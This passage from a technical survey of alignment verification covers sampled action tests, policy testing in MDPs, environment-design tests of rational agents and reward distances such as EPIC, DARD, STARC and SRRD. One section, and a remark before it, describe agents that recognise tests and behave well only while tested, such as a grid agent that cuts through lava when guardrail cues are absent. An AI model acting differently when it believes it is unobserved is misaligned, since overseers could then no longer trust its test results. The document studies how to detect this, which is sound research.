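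2. Run each of these bad policies many times in every state s. Record how often it takes an action b that costs more than ε by itself, so that Q∗(s, π∗(s)) − Q∗(s, b) > ε. This frequency estimates the chance that one question in s exposes the policy.
3. Try every test with one state, then every test with two, and so on. For each test and each bad policy, multiply the chances that the policy escapes exposure in each state. Stop at the first test for which even the policy most likely to escape does so with a probability below δ_fpr.

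The search is intractable for all but the simplest worlds. A world with 100 states has more than 79 million possible tests of up to five states and, with four actions per state, about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. The search can only sample these policies, and it has to run each bad one it samples repeatedly in all 100 states.

It also has a flaw that more computing power would not fix, because step 2 considers the loss from each action separately. Suppose that ε is 5 on the island and that an agent two steps from the goal walks into the edge of the grid, which leaves it where it was. One wasted step loses 4.86, as the detour through an extra land cell does, so the search treats it as acceptable. But an agent that does this forever earns a total of −10 instead of 38.6, a loss of 48.6 that no question can detect under this rule.

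Brown and colleagues also state that the test never fails an ε-aligned agent. This holds for agents that always choose the same action in a given state. A walker that takes the short cut 1% of the time is ε-aligned for ε = 0.1, but it fails whenever it takes the short cut during the test, because that action loses 2.061.

Picking test states at random takes much less work but tends to miss rare dangers. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, concludes that finite samples from a large space systematically include too few rare, high-loss states, and that oversight should therefore concentrate on safety-critical parts of the space. If one state in 100,000 is dangerous, 10,000 random test states will miss the danger about 90% of the time. Brown and colleagues instead used quick rules for picking states, and the evidence for these rules comes from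 simulations.

### Testing whether a known policy is good enough

Sometimes the tester knows the agent's policy but not its environment. For example, a company may have the code of a new recommendation system without knowing how users will respond to it. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide whether such a policy's value, averaged over the starting states, exceeds a threshold, such as the value of the system already in use.

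The tester knows the policy and the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It learns about them from a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. The tester fixes in advance what share of the samples each state-action pair will get, so it only has to decide when to stop.

At any point, the samples so far give an estimate p̂ of the transition probabilities, and p̂ implies an answer, say "above the threshold". The tester will be wrong if the true transition probabilities are some other q that implies "below". The evidence against a given q is

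Σ N(s, a) · KL(p̂, q),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs, N(s, a) is the number of samples from a pair, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the probabilities in q fit the observed frequencies for that pair. The tester stops once the evidence against every q with the opposite answer is at least

β = log(1/δ) + (|S| − 1) Σ log(e[1 + N(s, a)/(|S| − 1)]),

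where δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong answer and |S| is the number of states. The rule works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the evidence against the true transition probabilities never reaches β, however long the test runs. If the tester stops with a wrong answer, the true probabilities are among those with the opposite answer, so the evidence against them has reached β. This happens with probability δ at most.

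Ariu and colleagues also worked out how many samples this takes. As δ shrinks, the expected number divided by log(1/δ) approaches a constant T∗, where 1/T∗ is the average evidence per sample against the q that is hardest to rule out. They proved that no method with the same sampling shares and error guarantee can achieve a lower limit.

In the island example, suppose that only one step is uncertain. From the cell next to the goal, the agent reaches the goal with an unknown probability x and otherwise lands in the water. The value of the cell is −1 + 0.9 × (50x − 50(1 − x)) = 90x − 46, which is 35 if x is 0.9. To show that the value exceeds 26, the tester has to rule out every x up to 0.8. Each sample provides 0.0367 units of evidence on average, so T∗ is about 27, and the limit formula gives 82 samples for δ = 5%. With a threshold of 34.1, which is ten times closer to the true value, T∗ rises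 to about 1,900, or seventy times as much. The limit formula also underestimates the number of samples needed at ordinary error rates. For the threshold of 26, the stopping rule requires about 260 samples if the observed frequency is exactly 0.9, because β includes more than log(1/δ).

The computation is the hard part because the standard methods for finding the q that is hardest to exclude don't work here. Two sets of transition probabilities can each give a policy a value above the threshold of zero, while their average gives it a value below zero. In one of the paper's examples, the two values are about 0.87 and 0.13, but the averaged probabilities give −0.15. Ariu and colleagues instead fix an amount of evidence and ask how far the transition probabilities could push the value towards the other side of the threshold without exceeding that amount. This is equivalent to finding the best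 policy in an artificial world where the transitions act as the policy.

The solver with the proven guarantee searches a grid with one dimension per state-action pair, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of pairs. The experiments used a simpler solver without a guarantee, on worlds with two, three and five states. This simpler solver needed fewer samples than a method adapted from a related problem at every δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁵.

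The method has two gaps as a test of alignment. First, the natural threshold would be the best possible value minus ε, but the tester cannot calculate the best possible value without knowing the transition probabilities. Second, the method averages over starting states, whereas ε-alignment limits the loss in each one. Since no state's loss is negative, a small enough average loss also limits the loss in each state, but with 10,000 equally likely starting states, the average must be at most ε/10,000 to guarantee a loss of at most ε in every state. As the example shows, proving that a value lies within such a narrow margin takes a very large number of samples.

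### What rationality and control of the environment buy

Proposition 1 allows the agent to have any policy. If the agent is rational, every action it takes is optimal under one fixed reward, so a single observed action rules out all rewards under which that action would not be optimal. Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who can also design the environments needs only two to verify ε-alignment across an infinite family of worlds (Theorem 2). The reference agent's reward does not have to be linear, as it does for the aligned reward polytope.

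The proof starts with a lemma about similar rewards. Rescale both agents' rewards so that each has a lowest value of 0 and a highest value of 1. Lemma 2 is that if the two then differ by at most

ε(1 − γ)/2

in every state, the learned agent is ε-aligned in every environment with these states and this reference reward, whatever the actions and transitions. To see why, note that a difference of ε(1 − γ)/2 per step adds up to at most ε/2 over a whole run. The learned agent can therefore overrate its own policy by at most ε/2 and underrate the reference agent's best policy by at most ε/2. It follows its own policy because it rates that policy at least as highly, so the true difference in value between the two is at most ε.

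With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the rewards may differ by up to 0.05. Values range from 0 to 10, so a tolerance of 1 is a tenth of that range. Because of the rescaling, ε means the same thing whatever the units of the reference reward.

The tester cannot see the learned agent's reward but can find out whether it lies within this band by watching which gambles the agent accepts. In each state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that moves it permanently to either the reference agent's best state, with probability α, or its worst state. If the agent's normalised reward for the current state is x, staying is worth 10x and gambling is worth x + 9α, so it prefers to stay when x > α and to gamble when x < α.

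The two environments differ only in α. For a state that the reference agent values at 0.6, α is 0.55 in one environment and 0.65 in the other. The right answer is to stay when α is 0.55 and to gamble when it is 0.65. An agent passes if it gives the right answer in every state of both environments.

| Agent's normalised reward | Choice when α = 0.55 | Choice when α = 0.65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
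| 0.60 | Stay (6.00 against 5.55) | Gamble (6.45 against 6.00) | Pass |
| 0.64 | Stay (6.40 against 5.59) | Gamble (6.49 against 6.40) | Pass |
| 0.68 | Stay (6.80 against 5.63) | Stay (6.80 against 6.53) | Fail |
| 0.50 | Gamble (5.45 against 5.00) | Gamble (6.35 against 5.00) | Fail |

The table assumes that the agent has the same best and worst states as the reference agent. Brown and colleagues show that this assumption holds if the agent passes in all other states. Its reward then lies within the band everywhere, and Lemma 2 completes the proof.

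The test detects an agent that ranks A, C, B when the user ranks A, B, C. Suppose the user values B at 0.5, halfway between A and C. In state B, the agent should turn down a gamble with a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C, but it accepts because it ranks both A and C above B.

However, an agent whose reward is the same in every state is indifferent between all actions, so it may pass the test by chance. The proof fails for this agent because it divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here. The theorem therefore needs either the assumption that the agent's reward is not constant or a tester who can detect indifference. The test does not work for exact alignment (ε = 0) for a similar reason. Both gambles in the example then have α = 0.6, so an agent with exactly the opposite reward is indifferent between them.

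### How much the two environments cost

The theorem requires two queries, each of which returns a whole policy. In a world with 10,000 states, the agent must choose an action in 9,998 of them in each environment, for a total of 19,996 choices. One choice per state is enough because the agent is rational, whereas an agent that may make a mistake 1% of the time would need to give three million answers. The total is still about two choices per state, while an agent that can report its rewards needs to answer at most ten questions if those rewards are linear in ten shared features.

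According to Brown and colleagues, Amin and Singh proved in 2016 that a learner who can design environments can find another agent's full reward to within ε using on the order of log|S| + log(1/ε) queries, each of which again returns a whole policy. The log(1/ε) term comes from binary search. The learner can offer a gamble with α = 0.5 in every state, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the remaining uncertainty in every state with each round. Four rounds locate every reward to within about 0.03. The learner also has to find the states the agent likes best and least, which presumably accounts for the log|S| term. A tester needs neither search, because they can already work out from the reference reward where the answers should change.

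Testing a reward takes modestly fewer policies than learning it. For 10,000 states and a precision of 0.05, the two logarithms (to base 2) add up to about 18, so if the constants are small, learning takes perhaps ten times as many policies as testing. But learning also gives the learner the reward itself, which it can compare with any number of reference agents.

Theorem 2 also covers environments with different discount factors, but the tester must set the band for the largest one. The band is 0.05 for γ = 0.9, 0.005 for γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 for γ = 0.999. The agent with a reward of 0.64 in the table passes the test designed for γ = 0.9. In a world with γ = 0.99, its error of 0.04 can cause a loss of up to 0.04 × 99 = 3.96, well above the tolerance of 1. The band shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so no single pair of environments covers every discount factor.

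### Failing does not prove misalignment

Lemma 2 gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for ε-alignment. The agent in the table with a reward of 0.68 fails this condition because it overrates one state by 0.08. Suppose it agrees with the reference agent about every other state. The worst it can do is spend all its time in the overrated state when it should be elsewhere. It loses nothing on the first step, because every policy that starts in the same state collects the same reward on that step. With γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 over the later steps. The agent is therefore ε-aligned for ε = 1 in every environment with this γ, so its failure is a false negative.

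The mistake the tester observes is even smaller. By staying when α = 0.65, the agent gets 6.00 instead of 6.45 by the reference reward, a loss of 0.45. This proves that the agent is not exactly aligned in that environment, but the loss is within the tolerance ε. To prove that an agent is not ε-aligned, a tester has to offer better gambles. An agent that stays even when α = 0.72 gives up 9 × 0.12 = 1.08, which is more than ε. With more environments of this kind, a tester could sort agents into those that are certainly ε-aligned, those that are certainly not, and those that could be either.

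The theorem also assumes that the agent believes the stated odds and keeps the same reward after the test. An agent that recognises an artificial world of gambles as a test could answer according to the reference agent's reward and later act on its own reward.

### Agents that behave differently outside the test

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses agents that respond to signs of being tested. Its example is a ten-by-ten grid with a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a short cut through the lava. Both behave perfectly in all 1,000 layouts, and testing them on a million more of the same kind would not tell them apart.

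The main theorem has three assumptions: the test covers only a finite set of interactions, agents can respond to cues about the test, and there are two agents that behave alike throughout the test but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no such test can tell the two agents apart. This is because the probability of any record of the test is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's replies. These probabilities are the same for both agents, so the records have the same distribution.

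The theorem is correct, but assuming that two such agents exist already assumes nearly all of the conclusion. The proof does not use the cues, and it would work equally well for an agent that knows nothing about tests and merely errs in an untested state. Whether such pairs exist depends on the agents that a tester may face. They exist if any policy is possible. Among rational agents with a fixed, non-constant reward, Theorem 2 rules out any pair in which both pass and one loses more than ε elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this dependence and describes the theorem as a conditional limit, which holds when behaviour outside the test is unconstrained.

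A second result depends more on the cues. It limits how much an agent's behaviour can change between testing and use. Let I be the mutual information between everything the agent can observe and whether it is in a test. I is zero if the observations give no clue. If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I).

In the guardrail example, I is about 0.22 if the guardrails are the only cue, so the bound is 0.66. The agent with the short cut takes it in half of the real layouts and in none of the tests, a difference of 0.5. If the guardrails were missing in only 1% of real layouts, the difference would be 0.01 and the bound 0.08. The bound is loose, but it shows that a tester can limit the difference by making the test resemble real use. This is hard because the tasks themselves count among the observations, so I is zero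 only if every kind of situation is as common in the test as in use. The bound also covers only how often behaviour changes, not how much harm the change does.

### Soundness, generality and tractability

Agarwal (2026) makes a broader claim in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*. She argues that no verifier can be sound, general and tractable, though any two of these properties are possible together. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, general if it certifies every aligned system and its verdict covers all possible inputs, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system. She gives three arguments, based on computation, internal structure and finite evidence, and any one of them would be enough if valid.

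The argument from computation rests on established results. For a common type of neural network, checking even a simple linear condition on the outputs is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about their behaviour in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and treats undecidability and intractability as separate obstacles, either of which would rule out a universal verifier.

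These results describe the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, when an agent's policy is a finite table, checking its full action probabilities is sound and general, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the table. Verification becomes hard again when a short program represents a long table. A program with 30 bits of memory can be in over a billion states, so the running time of a check that takes one step per state grows exponentially with the program's memory.

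Agarwal's argument from internal structure is much weaker. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes its internal activity but none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that one version can be aligned and the other not, and concludes that a verifier that gives both the same verdict must be wrong about one. But the two versions would act identically in every situation, including untested ones. The evidence she cites concerns systems that agree on their training data and differ elsewhere, so it doesn't apply here. The assumption also contradicts the paper's own requirement that alignment depend only on what a system computes. The argument fails under Brown and colleagues' definition of exact alignment, which depends only on the policy, because two versions with the same policy are either both aligned or both misaligned.

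The argument from finite evidence resembles Proposition 1. A verifier with limited time can test only finitely many inputs, and for any finite set of inputs there are two systems that give the same outputs on that set but differ in alignment. This applies to verifiers that only observe outputs. A verifier that reads the systems' parameters could tell them apart without finding an input on which their outputs differ.

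The order of events also matters, because Agarwal picks the two systems after the verifier has fixed its inputs. Suppose a system should answer "yes" to every number below 0.65 and "no" to every number above it. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish a system that switches at 0.65 from one that switches at 0.69. A tester who knows the right boundary can try 0.64 and 0.66 instead. If the system has only one switching point, correct answers to both show that it switches within 0.01 of the boundary. The environments of Theorem 2 use the same method in every state at once. But if the system can give any pattern of answers, such as a wrong "no" only at 0.137, no finite set of questions can rule out every error. The impossibility therefore depends on how irregular the tester must allow the system to be.

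Agarwal accepts that weaker guarantees remain possible. One needs no assumption about the system's regularity. If a tester draws 299 situations at random from those that occur in use and the system handles all of them well, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such situations. The arithmetic is the same as for the walker, but the claim is now about an average over situations, not each one.

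Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove such guarantees for their collections of requirements, again for any kind of system. With their simplest method, which spends the same number of examples on every requirement, halving the error takes about eight times as many examples. A refined method, which examines many requirements roughly and a few closely, needs only about four times as many. Both methods require the system to be final before the tester draws the requirements and examples. A fixed set of questions, like a driver's test, does not meet this condition once developers can train their agents on it, so the tester has to draw new questions for each new agent.

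## Proofs about distances between reward functions

All the tests so far end in a pass or a fail. In the example with the path and the mud, agents with weights of (−1, −2.7) and (−1, −2) both fail, even though the first is much closer to passing. Developers often want to know how close a learned reward is to the intended one, for example to check whether the latest version improves on last week's. A reward distance measures this with a number computed directly from the two reward functions, without training a policy on either. Gleave and colleagues believed their 2020 distance was the first of this kind.

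Such a distance should be zero for a reward and its double, or for a reward and a shaped version of it. A metric in the mathematical sense does not allow this, because it gives zero only to identical objects. A pseudometric d drops that condition and keeps the others:

- d(x, x) = 0;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality is useful when consulting the reference reward takes a lot of time or money. A developer can collect human answers once, fit a proxy reward to them, and compare new learned rewards with the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the human's reward and a new learned reward is 0.1 from the proxy, the new reward is within 0.15 of the human's.

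### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues considered two simple designs before choosing their own distance. The first correlates the total rewards that two functions give to whole episodes. Shaping changes each total by the potential of the starting state, so when starting states vary, a large potential can push this distance arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The second measures the distance from one reward to the nearest equivalent of the other. It needs an optimisation for every comparison, and the result can depend on the order of the two rewards. In one undiscounted example with two states, the distance is 0.5 in one order and 1 in the other.

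Their preferred method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all shaped variants. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, when both the action and the next state are random, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

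Shaping by a potential Φ adds −Φ(s) to every reward for leaving s and therefore to m(s), so subtracting m(s) cancels it. The term γm(s′) cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constants.

One example is a world with two states, left and right, in which R is 1 for any move that ends on the right and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential used to shape R is 10 on the right and 0 on the left.

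| Transition | R | Shaped R | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the shaped reward has m(right) = −5 and m̄ = 0, so its canonical form is 0 − 4.5 + 5 − 0 = 0.5.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which assigns a weight to every transition. The distance is

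D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance D is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a reward does not change D. Gleave and colleagues proved that D is a pseudometric and that replacing either reward with an equivalent one leaves it unchanged.

EPIC can detect the difference in their example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C and an agent that ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the user and 1, 0 and 0.5 to the agent. With equal weight on all transitions, the correlation ρ is 0.5 and so is the distance. But if the coverage distribution leaves out every transition into C, only A and B remain, so the two rewards are perfectly correlated and the distance is 0.

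Another pair of rewards, Path and Cliff, shows why a distance can be more informative than watching trained agents. Both are defined on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, they have the same optimal policy, which goes along the middle row. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4 for falling. A tester who watched agents only on the grid without slipping could conclude that the rewards were equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

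### How much regret an EPIC distance allows

A distance of 0.27 means little by itself. Gleave and colleagues therefore proved a bound on regret, the value lost under the reference reward by following a policy chosen with another reward. If R is the reference reward and the learned agent follows an optimal policy for its own reward, the regret is at most

16K‖R‖(1 − γ)⁻¹D,

where ‖R‖ is the root mean square of R over the coverage distribution.

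K measures how well that distribution covers what the agents do. At every time step, the probability of any transition under either the learned agent's policy or the reference's optimal policy must be at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution. If either policy can produce a transition that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

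The factor of 16 is the product of three smaller factors. Errors in the learned reward can affect the values of both policies, which gives a factor of 2. D is half the distance between the normalised canonical rewards, which gives another factor of 2. The canonical form adds up four terms, so it can be up to four times as large as R, which gives the remaining factor of 4.

This bound can be very loose. With 32 states and 4 actions, there are 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 transitions, so K can be as high as 4,096 under uniform coverage. If γ = 0.95, the factor on ‖R‖D is then 16 × 4,096 × 20, or about 1.3 million.

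Even without the theorem, the regret of any policy in this world is at most 40 times the largest absolute reward, because each of the two values is at most 20 times that reward in size. The largest absolute reward is at most 64‖R‖, since 64 is the square root of 4,096, so the regret is at most 2,560‖R‖, whatever the distance. With K = 4,096, the theorem improves on this bound only if D is below 0.002.

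A coverage distribution closer to the two policies' own transitions would reduce K, but EPIC is supposed to avoid the need to find those policies. K cannot be less than 1, so the factor is at least 320 for this γ. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, without wasting weight on unlikely or impossible ones. The theorem is most useful as a guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

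Gleave and colleagues note that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. This is because in an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so even opposite rewards cause no regret.

### DARD: using the transition dynamics

EPIC's averages require rewards for moves between every pair of states, including impossible moves. On a ten-by-ten grid there are 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make only 360 moves between different cells. Including impossible moves is harmless if someone has written down the reward for every transition, but a learned reward is reliable only on transitions similar to its training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across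 a room. No training data resembles that move, so its learned reward is likely arbitrary.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the Pearson distance but changes the averages. It uses a model of the environment, which may itself be learned, to draw a next state S′ after s and a next state S″ after s′, with random actions A. The transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

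Wulfe and colleagues proved that this also cancels shaping and that DARD is a pseudometric. The first two terms in the brackets involve only moves that are possible under the model, but the third can involve an impossible one. For example, if the agent moves one cell north on the grid, S′ might be one cell south of its starting point and S″ two cells north of it, so the third term would involve a move of three cells. That is still much closer to a real move than most of the pairs in EPIC.

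The paper also reports that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps and is rewarded for getting closer to a goal. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so the noise in a learned reward can then outweigh the real differences. It also assumes that the environment will not change much after the comparison. The paper does not prove a regret bound for DARD.

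### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

A third approach starts by defining which rewards should count as the same. Skalse and Abate found three changes to a reward that leave the ranking of all policies intact: scaling, shaping, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes. EPIC and DARD ignore only the first two. *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), again including Gleave, introduces a family of distances that ignore all three. Each distance is computed in three steps.

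1. *Canonicalise.* Apply a linear function that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. One choice is to fix any policy π, such as acting at random, and replace R(s, a, s′) by Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which says how much better action a is than what π does on average in s. Shaping lowers Q^π and V^π by the same amount, Φ(s), so the difference is unchanged. Redistribution affects neither.
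2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its size, which removes the scale. The size can be the root of the sum of squares, for example, or the gap between the values of the best and worst policies. A reward that is zero everywhere after the first step stays zero.
3. *Measure.* Take the distance between the two results, using any measure that stays within constant factors of an ordinary one such as straight-line distance.

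Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is a pseudometric and is zero if and only if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

They then asked how well such a distance tracks regret, in a broader sense than the EPIC theorem uses. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of a policy under rewards R₁ and R₂, averaged over the starting states. Suppose someone moves from any policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that R₂ rates at least as highly. Let W be the largest possible loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst values under R₁. A distance d is

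- *sound* if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U·d for all pairs of rewards;
- *complete* if there is a constant L > 0 such that W ≥ L·d for all pairs, and d is zero between any two rewards that are each indifferent among all policies.

All STARC distances are sound and complete (Theorems 1 and 2). A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss, and complete if a large value always means that a large loss is possible.

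The proof of soundness applies the reasoning of Lemma 2 in Brown and colleagues to the normalised rewards.

The proof of completeness is geometric. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. A reward assigns each point a value that rises steadily in one direction, and two rewards that are far apart after normalisation point in clearly different directions. The set of points that policies can reach contains a small ball, which always includes two policies with equal value under R₂ but different values under R₁. The difference under R₁ grows with the angle between the rewards.

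It follows that any two sound and complete distances d₁ and d₂ are equivalent up to constants. For any pair of rewards,

L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂,

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument with the roles swapped bounds d₂ by a multiple of d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their family is essentially a complete answer to how one should measure distances between rewards.

The constants in the theorem depend on the environment and can be large. If two distances agree only to within a factor of ten, they can disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the reference. The theorem ensures that when one distance goes to zero, the other does too, but a developer may well be comparing two rewards that are both some way from the reference.

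### The dispute over EPIC

Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC is not sound in any environment (Theorem 4). A world with two rooms illustrates the problem. The agent can choose to stay or to switch rooms, and the chosen action always works. The reference reward is 1 for staying and −1 for switching, and the learned reward is the reverse. Both rewards also assign 100 to choosing to stay but ending up in the other room, and −100 to choosing to switch but remaining in place, although neither event can happen.

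With uniform coverage, the large shared numbers dominate the correlation, and the EPIC distance is only 0.01. But with γ = 0.9, the learned agent switches forever and earns −10 by the reference reward instead of 10, which is the largest possible loss. A STARC distance based on the root of the sum of squares is 2, its maximum. EPIC's regret bound still holds because the impossible events raise ‖R‖ to about 71, so the bound is about 905. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the range of values that policies can achieve, which is 20 here, rather than with ‖R‖.

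One defence of EPIC is that it is meant to hold across different dynamics. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included transitions that are impossible in training because they may become possible later. Suppose someone wires the controls the wrong way round, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it in place. The events worth 100 and −100 are now the only possible ones, and both agents always choose "stay". The small EPIC distance would then correctly indicate that the agents behave alike. Skalse and colleagues reply that a tester interested in a new environment can compute a STARC distance with that environment's dynamics. This works if the tester knows which environment to expect.

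EPIC's result in another of their examples is harder to justify. Suppose a world has two states, x and y, and two actions. One reward function gives 1 if action a in state x leads back to x, and 0.1 if it leads to y. The other swaps these two values, and both give 0 for everything else. Under either reward function, a policy's value is a positive multiple of how often it takes action a in state x, so the two rank all policies the same way, whatever the dynamics. Yet with uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, their EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as for two uncorrelated rewards. A large EPIC distance therefore does not show that there is any environment in which two agents would behave differently.

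The EPIC regret bound is also limited in scope. Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail unless the coverage distribution matches the one used for the canonical form, which draws s, a and s′ independently. Transitions recorded from a real agent do not meet this condition, because the next state depends on the current one.

They criticize DARD because it can still depend on the rewards for impossible transitions. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does, and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. DARD gives these rewards a positive distance if the coverage distribution includes all pairs of states. Wulfe and colleagues used coverage from real transitions, which would avoid the problem in this example, but the third term in DARD's average can still cause it in other worlds.

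### SRRD: when few transitions are available

All of these distances assume that a tester can look up or estimate the rewards they need. Sometimes the tester has rewards only for recorded transitions and cannot look up the rest. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, test EPIC under this limit in a world with eight states, one action and a reward that is constant apart from random shaping. Shaping should not change the canonical form of a given transition's reward, and it did not when all transitions were recorded. When about a third were missing, the canonical form had a standard deviation of 2.84 over 1,000 random shapings. When about 77% were missing, the standard deviation was 7.36, compared with an unshaped reward of 1.

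Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over groups of states that follow one another in the data. S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s (S₂ leaves out states where a run ends), and S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂. S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ the states that follow those. The canonical form is R(s, a, s′) plus the average of

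γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅).

The shaping cancels when each term is expanded. The first five terms use transitions that follow the dynamics, so the data are likely to contain them. The last two mix states from different parts of the data, but they include the transitions of the fourth and fifth terms, so the data should contain some examples. SRRD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

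Nyanhongo and colleagues proved upper limits on how much shaping can remain when transitions are missing. They assumed that the data contain nearly all the transitions that follow the dynamics. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, in absolute value. The relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC.

These limits are weaker evidence for SRRD than they look. A method with a lower upper limit on its error does not necessarily have a lower actual error. The relative error also divides the surviving shaping by the product of Z and the number of terms in the canonical form. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, which alone would account for the factor of two between them.

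SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. With batches of N samples, computation grows with N³ for SRRD and DARD but only with N² for EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues nevertheless preferred this approach to STARC, because the usual STARC distance requires estimating a policy's value function, which can take as much computation as training a policy. Skalse and colleagues consider this acceptable, since the policy is fixed and can simply act at random. Like EPIC and DARD, SRRD is designed to remove scaling and shaping but not redistribution.

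### Ranking all policies or sharing the best ones

A STARC distance between two rewards is zero only if they rank all policies in the same order. Exact alignment requires only that the learned agent's policy be optimal under the reference reward, so an agent can be exactly aligned even if its reward is very far from the reference.

Suppose an agent chooses once between A, B and C, which are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the reference agent, and then the run ends. The table compares four learned rewards. It uses a STARC distance that canonicalises with a random policy and uses the Euclidean norm both to normalise and to measure distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last column, W, is the largest loss of reference reward, as a share of the full range of 10, from moving to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward.

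| Learned values of A, B, C | Choice | Exactly aligned? | STARC distance | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, 0 | A | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 9 | A | Yes | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| 9, 10, 0 | B | No | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Any | Not guaranteed | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the second row chooses A, as the reference agent would, and its reward lies in the aligned reward polytope. Its STARC distance is still larger than the 1.41 expected for unrelated rewards, because it ranks B and C in the wrong order. The agent in the third row chooses B, so it is not exactly aligned, but it loses only 1 and its STARC distance is small.

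The last row also shows that the constants in the equivalence theorem allow a smaller distance to go with a larger possible loss. An agent that is indifferent to everything has a smaller distance than the agent in the second row but could lose slightly more.

The better criterion depends on what the tester plans to do. If the agent is finished, acts rationally and can always choose A, the order of B and C makes no difference, and a large distance would be a false alarm. If a developer plans to train a new agent on the learned reward, the whole ranking matters, because training may stop before it reaches the best policy. With the reward in the second row, a training step that replaced B with C would increase the learned reward but reduce the reference reward by 9.

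Other criteria could lie between these two. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong because it considers every pair of policies, and they suggest that a weaker definition might lead to more permissive distances.

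## Simulations of which action questions catch a misaligned agent

Sampled actions cannot verify that an arbitrary agent is exactly aligned, and searching directly for the best test states is far too slow. A tester who can only ask for actions therefore needs a quick rule for choosing states, and must test by experiment how well it works. Brown and colleagues tried three such rules. In all three, the tester chooses a set of states using only the reference reward, asks the learned agent what it would do in each, and fails the agent if any answer is suboptimal under that reward.

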